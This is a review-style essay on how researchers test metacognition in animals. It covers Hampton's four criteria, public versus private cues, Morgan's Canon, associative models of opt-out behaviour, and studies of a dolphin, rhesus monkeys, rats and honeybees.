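# Metacognition in Non-Human Animals: What the Tests Measure and What Remains Unclear

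## What metacognition is and how animal researchers test for it

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. A student does both when she doubts that she knows the answer to an exam question, skips it, and returns to it after finishing the questions she is sure of. If someone asks her why she skipped it, she can say that she could not remember the answer. Since 1995, when J. David Smith and colleagues published a study of a bottlenose dolphin, researchers have run experiments that let animals skip hard problems. But an animal cannot explain why it skipped a problem, and it can skip the right ones without judging its own knowledge, just as a student may raise her marks by skipping every question with a diagram, without checking what she remembers.

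### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s, and psychologists usually define it as "cognition about cognition". Researchers still cite the framework in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits cognition into an object level and a meta-level. Reading, memorising and retrieving happen at the object level. The meta-level holds a model of that activity, such as a student's running estimate that she has learned the dates but not the names. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level and updates the model. In control, information flows the other way and starts, continues or stops an activity, such as another half hour spent on the names. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings in no information, so a system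 that controls itself needs monitoring as a separate part. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

An animal that misjudges its own memory may still have metacognition, since people's monitoring can be inaccurate too. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item at their own pace and were told not to stop until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test. They then recalled 49% of the items. Monitoring also does not seem to be a single skill. People can judge how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall, but these three judgements do not correlate highly with one another. This gives some reason to expect that an animal might pass one kind of test and fail another.

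Researchers study monitoring in people mainly by asking them about it. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports as an imperfect instrument whose distortions are part of what they study. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* that verbal self-report does not suit comparative work, so researchers studying animals use behaviour instead.

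### Some terms

Putting a behaviour in the place of a report means adopting an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure and result that count as detecting it. A researcher might define hunger in rats as the number of pellets a rat eats in ten minutes. By that definition a rat that eats forty pellets is hungry, and there is nothing further to argue about. There is still the matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity that researchers say it measures. If bored rats eat as much as hungry ones, the pellet count has poor construct validity as a measure of hunger, however reliably two laboratories can reproduce it. (How much an operational definition can settle is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

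A first-order mental state, such as a percept, a memory or an expected reward, is about the world. A second-order state, such as the belief that one has forgotten something, is about another of one's own mental states. Comstock (2019) gives the example of a reader who sees two capitalised words on a page and is not sure what they mean. Her attention is on the ink marks and what they stand for, and Comstock counts this as first-order. If she goes on to think about whether she remembers the definition, she has moved to the second order. In this example, the uncertainty itself is first-order. An animal could likewise be uncertain without knowing that it is, and its behaviour may look much the same in either case.

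Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, make the same distinction in different terms. A stimulus produces a primary representation, and a secondary representation operates on the primary one. Someone who calls a picture "old" in a memory test because it looks familiar needs only the primary representation. They add that telling one bodily state from another does not count as metacognition either. A rat that has learned to press one lever when hungry and another when full is responding to an internal state, but hunger is not a cognitive state.

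### Hampton's four criteria

The psychologist Robert Hampton set out what a laboratory demonstration has to contain. According to Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, there are four requirements:

1. The subject performs a primary task, which an observer can see and score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. Performance on that task varies. If the subject is always right, there is nothing for any other behaviour to track.
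3. The subject also has a secondary response, again observable, from which researchers can infer monitoring or control. Skipping a question is one example and spending longer on hard material is another.
4. The researchers check explicitly that the primary performance and the secondary response correlate.

Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, reprinted the list in full a decade later because so many investigators had adopted it.

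Consider an invented jay. It sees a picture on a screen, waits either 5 or 60 seconds, and then has to peck the same picture out of four. A right answer earns a mealworm and a wrong one earns nothing. On half of the trials an extra key lights up beside the four pictures, and pecking it ends the trial and delivers a seed, which the jay likes less than a mealworm but is certain to get. The key is an opt-out response, meaning a secondary response that lets the subject skip a trial. Much of the literature calls it the uncertainty response. After 400 trials the record looks like this:

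| Delay | Right answers with no key available | Trials declined with the key available | Right answers on the trials it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| 60 seconds | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The jay meets all four criteria. Its choices among the pictures can be scored, its accuracy ranges from 90% to 50%, and pecking the key is a separate visible act. It declines six times as many long-delay trials as short-delay ones. Overall, it is correct on 115 of the 130 trials it chooses to take (88%), compared with 140 of the 200 it cannot decline (70%).

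Hampton thinks the correlation is most convincing when the experimenter directly manipulates what the subject knows. Suppose that on 20 further trials the screen stays blank instead of showing a picture, and the jay declines 18 of them. The experimenter doesn't have to infer from accuracy that the jay lacks the answer on those trials, because it saw no picture to remember.

### Why a pass does not identify a mechanism

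A second invented jay responds only to the length of the wait. It declines a random 10% of the short-delay trials and a random 60% of the long-delay ones. Its memory is as good as the first jay's, so it gets 81 of its 90 remaining short-delay trials right and 20 of its 40 remaining long-delay trials, for a total of 101 of 130, or 78%, which is still above 70%. Like the first jay, it varies in accuracy, has a visible secondary response, and declines more often where it does worse. It therefore passes, even though its decision to decline a trial doesn't depend on whether it remembers the picture on that trial.

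The two jays' results differ within a single delay. At 60 seconds, the first jay is right on 75% of the trials it chooses to take and 50% of the trials it is forced to take, so it must be declining the trials on which its memory is worse. The second jay is right on 50% of both kinds. However, the first jay's scores do not show how it identifies the trials to decline.

Hampton accepts all this. His criteria define metacognition broadly, by what it achieves, so an animal that meets them could be using any of several mechanisms. He describes four and says the list is unlikely to be complete.

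Environmental cues are signs of difficulty in the stimulus or the surroundings. A pub-quiz player whose team has always done badly on sport may rely on those past results and pass on every sport question before hearing it in full. In animal experiments, the cue may be two tones close together in pitch or two very similar images. It may also be something the experimenter didn't plan, such as a noise in the corridor or an itch that distracts the animal and that it learns to associate with failure. To rule out such cues, researchers can use a generalisation test, in which they change the stimuli or conditions and see whether the animal declines the difficult trials straight away, before it can learn which new stimuli are rarely rewarded.

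Behavioural cues come from what the animal itself does. Someone filling in a form may notice that his pen has been hovering over a box for ten seconds, and leave the box blank. Hampton reports that monkeys in matching tests often look back and forth between the options before choosing, and animals generally take longer over answers that turn out wrong. In Hampton's interpretation, an animal that has no answer ready is slow to give one, and it can learn that slowness goes with missing the reward. The hesitation therefore need not mean that the monkey knows it is unsure. Researchers can test this by asking for the secondary response before the choices appear, when the animal cannot yet hesitate between them.

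Response competition could explain opting out without any cue. Suppose a bird has a weak, constant tendency to peck the opt-out key. A strong tendency to peck one of the pictures will override it. If the bird has only a weak tendency to peck any picture, it may peck the opt-out key instead, without having judged its own ignorance. This could explain the invented jay's choices, because its key lights up beside the pictures. If the key appeared alone, before the pictures or after the answer, the two responses could not compete.

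Introspection, finally, is what most people think of when they hear the word metacognition. For example, a man who tries and fails to recall his neighbour's name may say only "good morning". He recognises the difficulty from the state of the memory itself. Hampton distinguishes several ways this might work in a monkey, some much less demanding than others. The monkey might detect only that a memory is present, with no access to its content. It might retrieve an image and judge by how vivid it is, or it might try to recall the episode in which it saw the picture. Hampton allows that introspection need not involve consciousness, though the two are closely linked in humans. Because monkeys cannot describe the experience, he thinks researchers can conclude that a monkey is introspecting only by ruling out the other explanations.

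### Public and private cues

Hampton considers the distinction between public and private cues more important than the list of four mechanisms. A public cue is a sign of difficulty that an onlooker could use as well as the subject, such as the stimulus, the delay or a visible hesitation. A private cue is one that only the subject has, such as the strength of its own memory. You use a private cue when a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, because only you can search your memory for it. You use public cues when a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. You can say yes without searching your memory, because you know your training and roughly what six-year-olds ask. Your friend knows those things too, so his guess would be about as good as yours.

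This gives a practical test. If an observer who sees only what happens in the experiment could predict the animal's errors as well as its opt-out responses do, researchers don't need to assume that the animal consults anything private. An observer with a clock could predict the second jay's errors this well. For the first jay, the observer would need at least to time its hesitations, and an experimenter would have to test whether that was enough.

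The line between public and private is not always clear. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (2021) discusses wavering, in which an animal moves towards one option and then the other. An onlooker can see the movement, but only the animal can feel it, through its sense of its own limbs. Hampton would class wavering as public, but someone interested in where the animal gets its information might not.

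A second difficulty is that people constantly use public cues when they judge their own knowledge. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) raise this as an objection to rejecting every animal result that an external cue could explain, and the objection is fair. A student who expects to do badly on a chapter because it is long and full of definitions is using a public cue, and she is being metacognitive by Hampton's own broad definition. Excluding public cues can establish a narrower claim, that the animal has some access to its own states that an onlooker lacks.

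An animal can learn to use a private cue through ordinary associative learning. Hampton sees no reason why a perceived weakness of memory could not become linked to a response and its reward, as a light or a tone can. An animal could learn by trial and error to peck the opt-out key whenever its memory feels faint. It is therefore more useful to ask what the animal has learned to respond to than whether its behavior reflects associative learning or metacognition, a contrast drawn in much of the literature.

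### Morgan's Canon

Hampton's procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever favours introspection. Comparative psychologists have had a rule for this, Morgan's Canon, for more than a century. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that nobody should attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental process when one lower in mental evolution can fairly explain it.

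Morgan defended the Canon on evolutionary grounds. If higher faculties developed out of lower ones, a given animal may be at a stage where the higher ones have not yet appeared, so a scientist needs positive reasons before assuming that they have. Many people take the Canon for a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan granted that it may often seem simpler to credit an animal with reason than to trace its behaviour to a complicated set of past experiences. He replied that simplicity is no test of truth, since creation by direct command is a simpler account of living things than evolution. He added that the Canon does not exclude the higher interpretation of a particular act when there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

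Smith and several co-workers, quoted by Crystal, wrote that the Canon "has seldom had a fatter target to shoot at" than animal metacognition. Crystal and Foote cite the Canon to place the burden of proof on metacognitive explanations. They argue that it is inappropriate to explain data by secondary representations if associative learning that works on primary ones can produce the same data. The Canon had a large effect on research. Experimenters designed study after study to rule out one more simple explanation, and theorists built mathematical models of learning to see whether a simulated animal with no metacognition would behave like the real ones. According to Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, editors and reviewers even recommended that journals reject papers when such a model fitted the results.

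Smith and his co-authors think this was a mistake. They compared an associative model with one that assumes the animal monitors its uncertainty, using the same macaque's data. Each model had two adjustable parameters, so by that measure neither was simpler. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, reports that several philosophers reject the Canon more generally as a basis for choosing between explanations of behaviour, and that one of them would replace it with the ordinary standards of evidence that all sciences share. Working scientists are more supportive of it. In the survey *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of respondents agreed that the Canon matters for interpreting experiments, although many of those who commented called it ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly.

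Morgan's proviso may have mattered as much as his rule. Once rhesus monkeys had passed several tests that each ruled out a different simple explanation, it became hard to explain all the results by association alone. In 2019 Beran described that debate as having mostly subsided, with Crystal still urging caution. Researchers had moved on to debating whether the animals' flexible decisions involve second-order states at all, or only first-order ones such as an estimate of risk, and whether "procedural" monitoring, which uses no concepts of mental states, counts as metacognition.

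### Three families of task

The experiments are of three types, in which the animal can decline trials, bet on its answers or look for missing information. Each type has different weaknesses. Hampton seems right that behavioural cues could influence bets placed after an answer, since the animal has just experienced how long it took to respond. Subias and colleagues treat such bets as free of this problem.

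| Family | Secondary response | Rival explanation that troubles it most | What helps to rule the rival out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Skips the trial, often for a smaller but certain reward | Environmental cues: the animal avoids stimuli or delays that have paid badly | New stimuli or a new kind of task, with no time to relearn |
| Betting | Stakes more or less on an answer it has already given | Behavioural cues: the animal bets low after a slow answer | Checking whether bets still track accuracy when response times are equal |
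| Looking | Seeks missing information before it chooses | Response competition: an animal that knows where the food is reaches for it before it does anything else | A more valuable reward, which should make the animal look less if competition is at work |

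## Declining hard perceptual trials

The oldest experiments of this kind test perception. A researcher picks something that varies along a scale, such as pitch or brightness, and sets a boundary on it. The animal earns a reward for making one response to stimuli above the boundary and a different response to stimuli below it. Because perception is noisy, animals misclassify stimuli near the boundary more often than those far from it, so the researcher can set the difficulty of each trial in advance. According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, monkeys can use an opt-out response on the trials they are most likely to get wrong. Not every species does this readily; capuchin monkeys, for example, are reluctant to opt out at all.

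### From a dolphin to honeybees

In a 1995 study, Smith and colleagues tested one bottlenose dolphin. Each trial began with a tone, and the dolphin earned a reward by pressing one paddle if the tone was 2100 Hz and another if it was lower. The lower tones ranged from obviously low to so close to 2100 Hz that the dolphin could only guess. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely used this paddle when the tone was clearly low and used it most for tones it could barely tell from 2100 Hz. People who did the same task behaved in nearly the same way. On difficult tones the dolphin also slowed down and wavered between the paddles, the kind of behavioural cue that worries Hampton.

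Pressing the third paddle led to an easy trial, which almost guaranteed a reward. The dolphin could therefore have learned that after certain tones this paddle was more likely to lead to a reward than the other two. Most of the later argument is about whether the dolphin learned anything more than this.

Two years later, Smith's group tried a visual version with two rhesus monkeys and a group of people. Subjects saw a box of lit pixels on a screen and had to classify it as sparse or dense, or skip the trial. Monkeys and people both skipped most often when the density was close to the boundary between the two categories. In their 2015 review of formal models, Smith and colleagues note that people who respond like this say they skipped because they felt unsure, while macaques give no such report.

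That review also describes a later version of the task, which Smith's group published in 2013. The box had 60 possible levels of density, with 1 to 30 counted as sparse and 31 to 60 as dense. A right answer earned food, and a wrong one brought a timeout before the next trial. The opt-out response brought up the next trial, with no food, no timeout and no information about whether an answer would have been right. Over about 3,000 trials, a macaque called Murph opted out mainly around levels 30 and 31.

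In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal tested rats for metacognition, using a design adapted from Hampton's work on monkeys. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes the procedure. The rat first heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. Noises of up to 3.62 seconds counted as short and those of 4.42 seconds or more as long. Two holes in the wall then lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one of them, two levers came out, and it could press one for "short" or the other for "long". The correct lever produced six food pellets and the wrong one none. If the rat chose the other hole, it got three pellets and skipped the test. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) reports that on a third of the trials, only the hole leading to the test lit up, so the rat had to take it.

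The rats declined more often as the noise approached the boundary. Their accuracy also fell with difficulty, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to. However, these results come from only three of the eight rats that Foote and Crystal trained. The other five took the test about 98% of the time, and the researchers concluded that they had not learned what the holes were for. *Metacognition in the Rat*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that they had. A rat that guesses at random wins six pellets half the time, for an average of three, which is what it gets for declining, so a rat that can do any better than guess should always take the test.

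According to the essay's reading of the published graphs, one of the other three rats declined 0% of the easiest trials and 15% of the hardest, another declined 40% and 70%, and the third declined 20% and 45%. The essay also notes that even a rat that seldom declined the hardest trials got about 75% of them right when it could decline, but slightly under 50% when it could not. Skipping trials it would have failed cannot explain a gap this wide. If a rat skips 15% of the hardest trials and gets 75% of the rest right, it should score at least about 64% when it has no choice, even if it would have failed every trial it skipped. Either the forced trials disrupted the rats in some other way, or there were too few of them to give reliable percentages.

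Foote's thesis reports a second attempt, in which eight rats could ask to hear the noise again, and concludes that the data show metacognition. Foote and Crystal were more cautious when they published the method in 2012. In the passage the essay quotes, they call the pattern of data mixed and say it casts doubt on earlier findings of metacognition in rats. The evidence for metacognition from rats on perceptual tasks is therefore weak, and the researchers who collected it seem to agree.

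Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, tested free-flying honeybees, which have the smallest brains of any animal in this literature. In a visual task, a right choice led to sugar and a wrong one to bitter quinine, but a bee could also leave the trial without choosing. In the easy trials, the reward was clearly above or below a visual reference (Discover, *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, 2013). Other trials were hard, and some were impossible. The bees left difficult trials more often than easy ones, which raised their success rate, and they did the same in a new task.

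An earlier conference abstract, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (Perry and Barron, 2012), reported the pattern in only a subset of the bees. These bees also took longer to leave the more difficult trials. Perry and Barron leave open whether the bees assessed their uncertainty or learned by association which displays to avoid. In *What bees don't know can help them* (The Conversation), Perry adds that nobody knows which would be simpler for a bee. Associative learning would still require the bee's brain to distinguish difficult trials from easy ones and weight them differently, and computing uncertainty might be no more complicated than that.

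### Learning what a hard trial is worth

The objection that these animals merely avoid stimuli that have paid badly is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a right answer pays 1, an error costs 1, and declining is worth 0.2. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 2*p* − 1. An animal that is right 95%, 75% and 50% of the time at three levels of difficulty faces these choices:

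| Difficulty | Accuracy | Average value of answering | Value of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.9 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Medium | 75% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| Hard | 50% | 0 | 0.2 | Decline |

An agent that has learned only these average values will decline every hard trial and no others. Over 300 trials, 100 at each level, it earns 160, while answering everything would earn it 140. It is right on 85% of the trials it takes, but would be right on 73% if it answered them all. Like the jay that relied on the length of the wait, it meets all of Hampton's criteria. If the experimenter raises the value of declining to 0.6, the agent will start to decline medium trials too, and would appear to an observer to have become more cautious.

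In this example the agent can tell how difficult each trial is. Real stimuli lie on a continuum and the animal perceives them imprecisely, so theorists needed a fuller model. Smith, Beran and colleagues, who favour a metacognitive interpretation of the monkey results, built one of the most influential in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* (2008). They were concerned that many experimenters had rewarded the opt-out response directly, and they used simulations to find out how much this mattered.

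Their model is a mathematical form of the response competition that Hampton describes. In the sparse/dense task, a stimulus at level 10 might look to the animal like anything from level 8 to level 12. The tendencies to respond "sparse" and "dense" are each strongest at their own end of the scale and decay exponentially towards the middle. The tendency to opt out is the same at every level because opting out always has the same consequence. It is the strongest of the three only near the middle, so that is where the animal opts out.

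The simulated animal also does better on the trials it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take. Suppose two boxes have the same density, but one looks clearly sparse and the other looks borderline. The simulated animal classifies the one that looks clearly sparse and skips the other, which it would have been more likely to get wrong. So this model can reproduce this difference in accuracy within a single level of difficulty, which the agent in the table cannot.

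Crystal writes that this model changed his mind. He had believed that a metacognitive explanation was required when animals declined hard trials more often and were more accurate on trials they chose to take. Because the model produced both results without metacognition, his own rat experiment no longer supported the conclusion he had drawn from it. In that experiment, though, the rat chose a hole before the levers came out, so the tendencies to press them could not compete directly with the tendency to decline. Applying the model there requires assuming that a strong tendency to press a lever also strengthens the response that leads to the lever.

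Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, reached a similar result by starting from payoffs. In their model the animal perceives a stimulus with some random error and then makes whichever response has the highest expected payoff, given how the stimulus seems to it. If the stimulus seems to have intensity *x*, the expected payoff of the response that is correct for stimulus S₁ is

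Q₁(*x*) = P(S₁ | *x*) × A

where A is the size of the reward and P(S₁ | *x*) is the probability that S₁ caused the impression *x*. The payoff of declining is the same for every *x*.

When they applied this to the rats, they ran into the problem that the LessWrong essay describes. With six pellets for a right answer and three for declining, the model predicts that a rat will never decline. They therefore assumed that the rats were averse to risk, so that six pellets felt less than twice as good as three. They replaced A with A*ᶜ* and found that *c* = 0.46 best matched how often the rats declined. A rat should then decline whenever its chance of being right is below about 73%, since 0.5^0.46 is roughly 0.73.

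The model fit the data adequately, with two failures. It declined too few of the easiest trials, and it predicted better accuracy on chosen trials at every duration, whereas the rats showed this only at the hardest. There is also reason to doubt its assumption that rats dislike risk, since the essay quotes Foote and Crystal's 2007 paper as saying that rats are prone to risk in a similar situation. But a metacognitive explanation needs the same assumption, because even a rat that knew precisely how unsure it was would earn more pellets by guessing, and so would have reason to decline only if it disliked risk.

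Jozefowiez and colleagues say that their model contains no metacognition. But P(S₁ | *x*) is the chance that the response for S₁ would be correct, and this literature calls any estimate of that chance confidence. The model's animal learns this estimate as an expected amount of food and has no belief about its own perception. Whether the estimate is a first-order state that happens to track accuracy or a simple kind of metacognition depends on how metacognition is defined. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued for treating such states as first-order estimates of risk.

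Mike Le Pelley's 2012 model shows how an animal might acquire these values. It stores a value for each combination of stimulus and response and updates it after each trial according to the outcome. Repeated errors near the boundary lower the values of responding "sparse" or "dense" there. According to Crystal, the model reproduces the main results of the rat study, of Hampton's memory experiments and of several experiments designed to rule out associative learning. Le Pelley offered it as an example of what associative learning could do, not as the best possible theory of such learning.

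### Making the outcomes harder to learn from

In most of these experiments the animal learned immediately whether it had answered correctly, which Le Pelley's model requires. In 2006 Smith's group withheld this information until the end of each block of trials and then delivered the outcomes in a different order. For example, a monkey that got three trials right in a block of four would receive three pieces of food and a timeout at the end, with no sign of which trial led to which outcome. The monkeys still declined the most difficult trials.

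Delaying feedback until the end of a block rules out the explanation that an error makes the monkey avoid the stimulus it has just seen, but it is weaker evidence against slower learning. If one hard trial (50% right) replaces an easy one (95% right), the block will contain 0.45 fewer right answers on average. A learner that compared enough blocks could work out which stimuli reduced its rewards, though Smith and colleagues argue that this arrangement blocks the usual routes of habit learning. A monkey might also rely on values it learned in earlier training with immediate feedback.

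Changing the task addresses that last possibility. The 1997 work included a version in which the monkeys judged whether two densities were the same or different, so no particular density was always hard. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) moved people and monkeys through a series of qualitatively different tasks. Feedback was again deferred and out of order, so the monkeys could not learn from the outcomes of individual trials which stimuli in a new task to avoid. They still opted out selectively on the hardest trials.

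Jozefowiez and colleagues had expected tasks like these to be a problem for their model. The model can explain why a monkey keeps opting out sensibly in a new task if the stimuli vary along the same dimension as before, because the old payoffs still apply. It can also explain this when the dimension is new, if the animal generalises from the old one. When the stimuli have too little in common for the animal to generalise, the model has no payoffs to compare.

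The response-strength model of 2008 seems harder for the experiments to exclude than explanations based on the history of particular stimuli, because it does not require the monkey to have learned anything about hard stimuli. It requires only a weak, constant tendency to opt out and classification responses that are weaker for ambiguous stimuli. Because the tendency to opt out is not tied to any stimulus, it can carry over to any task with the same opt-out response. A monkey that can do the new task must have learned to classify the clear stimuli, whatever the timing of the feedback, and its classification responses could weaken as stimuli become less like those. Crystal argues on these grounds that the deferred-feedback results are also compatible with the model.

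### Opting out for nothing

If an animal gets food for opting out, it may come to like the opt-out response for its own sake. Smith and colleagues therefore removed this reward, as in the 2013 version of the sparse/dense task. Monkeys still opted out of difficult trials, and they did the same when judging numbers of objects in a study by Beran and others. So the response can persist without its own food reward.

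Jozefowiez and colleagues are puzzled by the demand that opting out go unrewarded. They imagine a test that pays 100 dollars for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Someone who knows that she does not know the answer should still guess, since declining also pays nothing. Metacognition lets her judge how likely she is to be right, but the rewards determine what she should do. On this view, an experimenter has to make opting out worthwhile before any animal will do it, and rewarding it does not invalidate the test.

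Monkeys that get no food for opting out can still get food faster by skipping hard trials, because errors delay the next trial. Suppose that every trial takes 5 seconds, a correct answer brings one pellet, and an error adds a 20-second timeout. Half the trials are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 50%. A monkey that answers everything gets about 4.1 pellets a minute. One that skips all the hard trials gets about 5.2, even if skipping takes as long as answering. Removing the food reward for opting out therefore rules out the idea that monkeys opt out because that response itself brings food. They may still have learned to avoid timeouts, or learned which choices bring food fastest.

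### Opting out with something else in mind

Researchers can also test whether opting out uses the same mental resources as classifying. In the 2013 experiment, Smith's group gave macaques a second task during the sparse/dense task to occupy part of their working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind briefly while using it). The extra load disrupted opting out far more than it disrupted either classification. If "sparse", "dense" and the opt-out response were all learned reactions to how the box looks, the load should have affected them about equally.

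Smith and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which a memory load sharply reduced how often people felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue. They conclude that the opt-out response depends on working memory or deliberate attention in a way that the other responses do not, but they do not conclude that the macaques were conscious of doubt.

This counts against an explanation that the deferred-feedback experiments do little to rule out. The LessWrong essay proposes that the rats sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and learned to decline the medium ones. That would explain why they did so badly on medium noises when they could not decline, because they would have had no lever for "medium". A macaque could likewise use the third response to label boxes of middling density. But then that response would be a perceptual classification like the other two, and a memory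 load should not affect it in particular.

The result is also awkward for the response-strength model. The model can reproduce it if the constant tendency to opt out is lowered whenever the monkey is under load, but nothing in the model explains why load should lower it. Smith and colleagues say that associative modellers have no way to account for the result, which may be a little too strong. In this task only the two classification responses could earn food, and a distracted monkey might fall back on the responses that had earned it food before. Someone would have to build this claim about motivation under load into a model and test it. Still, of all the controls described here, the memory load does the most to separate opting out from ordinary classification.

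### What a good fit proves

By 2015 modellers could reproduce a large share of the opt-out results without metacognition, and researchers were now debating what this showed. Smith and colleagues compared two models using data from one macaque, Murph. The data consisted of 180 proportions (three responses at each of 60 levels). Their associative model was a response-strength model like the one from 2008. In the metacognitive model, the monkey set two confidence criteria on the density scale and opted out whenever a box seemed to fall between them. The best positions for these criteria were levels 27.1 and 34.2.

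Both models fit the data well, with an average error per proportion of 0.019 for the associative model and 0.014 for the metacognitive one. Smith and colleagues did not conclude that the metacognitive model was better, because they went on to show that the two were practically the same. Both predict opting out over a band in the middle of the scale, and they differ only in how they define the band's width. When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was 0.0013. They then simulated 17 animals with uncertain regions ranging in width from zero to more than half the scale. As the region widened in the metacognitive model, the threshold for opting out rose in the associative model, and a simple curve relating the two accounted for 99.93% of the variation.

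Smith and colleagues conclude that neither fit reveals what goes on in the animal. It is a logical error to argue that because an associative animal would produce these data, Murph must be an associative animal. Other processes could produce the same data, just as a person carrying an umbrella may be expecting rain or avoiding the sun. They contrast this with a case in which fitting a model was informative because the model made a prediction that could fail. According to one theory of categorisation, animals remember individual examples of a category and compare new items with all of them. An ideal example can never be close to every remembered one, so the theory predicts that animals will not always accept it. But a macaque accepted it as often as possible, and the model was off by about 10 percentage points for each type of item.

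Crystal thinks this criticism misses the purpose of the associative models, which he does not offer as accurate descriptions of a rat or a monkey. If a model without metacognition produces the supposed signature of metacognition, the signature is not enough to demonstrate metacognition. This possibility is like a confounding variable, which an experimenter has to deal with before claiming a result. Pointing out flaws in the details of the model does not remove the confound.

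The two positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. Crystal needs only the claim that the opt-out curve fails to distinguish the explanations, and Smith and colleagues have given the best demonstration of this. Their demonstration does rule out concluding that the animals were merely associating. Jozefowiez and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals may lack metacognition. They also argued in 2009 that proof of metacognition would have to come from a metacognitive model that fitted better than its rivals, and that no such model existed. Six years later, a metacognitive model fitted Murph's data slightly better than its rival, but the two models were too similar for this to settle the question.

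Crystal wants theorists to specify the stages of information processing in a metacognitive animal, so that experimenters can look for situations where this model and an associative one make different predictions. Smith and colleagues trust experiments such as the memory-load test. In a later paper, *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, Smith, Jackson and Church warn that the long dominance of associative descriptions may limit what researchers understand about animal minds. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract, still starts from the debate between associative and non-associative explanations.

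The two camps also reason in opposite directions from the similarity between monkeys and people. Smith and colleagues start with people, who say they opt out because they are unsure, and argue that when two related species produce nearly identical curves, it is simpler to explain both the same way. Jozefowiez and colleagues agree that both should have the same explanation, but suggest that if a model without metacognition can account for the monkeys' behavior, researchers should find out whether it can also account for people's.

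## Declining memory tests

In a perceptual test, the animal can perceive what makes a trial hard when it decides whether to opt out. A monkey can learn, for example, to opt out whenever it sees a box of middling density. In a memory test, the difficulty can depend on what the animal has retained. Two trials may have the same picture, wait and choices, but the monkey may remember the picture on only one of them. This is why Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, consider memory tests less tied to the stimulus than perceptual ones. The researcher can also offer the opt-out response before the test appears, so that hesitation between the alternatives can't explain why the animal opts out.

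Smith's group ran the first such experiment in 1998, with two rhesus monkeys called Abel and Baker. A monkey saw four random polygons one after another, then a single polygon, and could report whether it came from the list or opt out. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and Abel and Baker opted out more often when the polygon came from the middle. The researchers assigned 101 polygons to the list positions at random, so a polygon's appearance did not indicate its position. This rules out appearance as a cue for opting out, but not hesitation or response competition, because the opt-out response was available at the same time as the two answers.

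Both monkeys opted out most often when the polygon was not on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but Baker usually got them right. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow to answer "no", in which case he may have been opting out whenever he was slow. Baker may also have used the opt-out response as a second way to report that a shape looked unfamiliar. In a yes-or-no test, the monkey already answers by judging whether the shape is familiar, so it is hard to tell a judgement about the polygon from a judgement about memory.

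### Hampton's two monkeys

*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) used a different memory task, delayed matching to sample, in which the subject sees one image (the sample), waits, and then has to pick it out of several. Two male rhesus monkeys worked at a touchscreen with four new images each day. At the end of the wait, before the four images came up, the monkey had to touch an icon. On two-thirds of the trials it could choose between two icons, one to take the test and one to decline it. On the remaining third, only the test icon appeared, so the monkey had to take the test. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining always earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

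These payoffs avoid a difficulty with the rat experiment, where guessing earned as much on average as declining. A monkey that guesses among four images is right a quarter of the time. If it values a peanut at less than four pellets, it does better on average to decline when it has forgotten, even if it is indifferent to risk.

During training, Hampton lengthened the wait until the monkeys' accuracy was between chance and perfect, then let them choose whether to take the test. They were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. The length of the wait could not explain this difference because it was the same on every trial. The images also changed daily, so the monkeys could not rely on long experience of which ones were hard to remember.

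The monkeys might still have used unplanned events during the wait, such as noises or bouts of grooming, as signs that they were likely to fail. Hampton therefore inserted occasional trials that were normal except that no sample appeared. These trials gave the monkeys nothing to remember, but noises and grooming should have been no more common than usual. The monkeys declined the great majority of these tests.

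A monkey might decline a test on a trial with no sample simply because the trial is unusual. Hampton's last stage helps address this objection. Every earlier trial that offered a choice had used the same delay, and Hampton now varied it from 12.5 to 200 seconds. The monkeys declined more tests after long delays and rarely declined after short ones, although they had never before had the option to decline after a short delay. In one monkey's results, reproduced by Crystal and Foote, the advantage in accuracy on chosen tests over forced tests was largest at the long delays, where accuracy on forced tests fell furthest.

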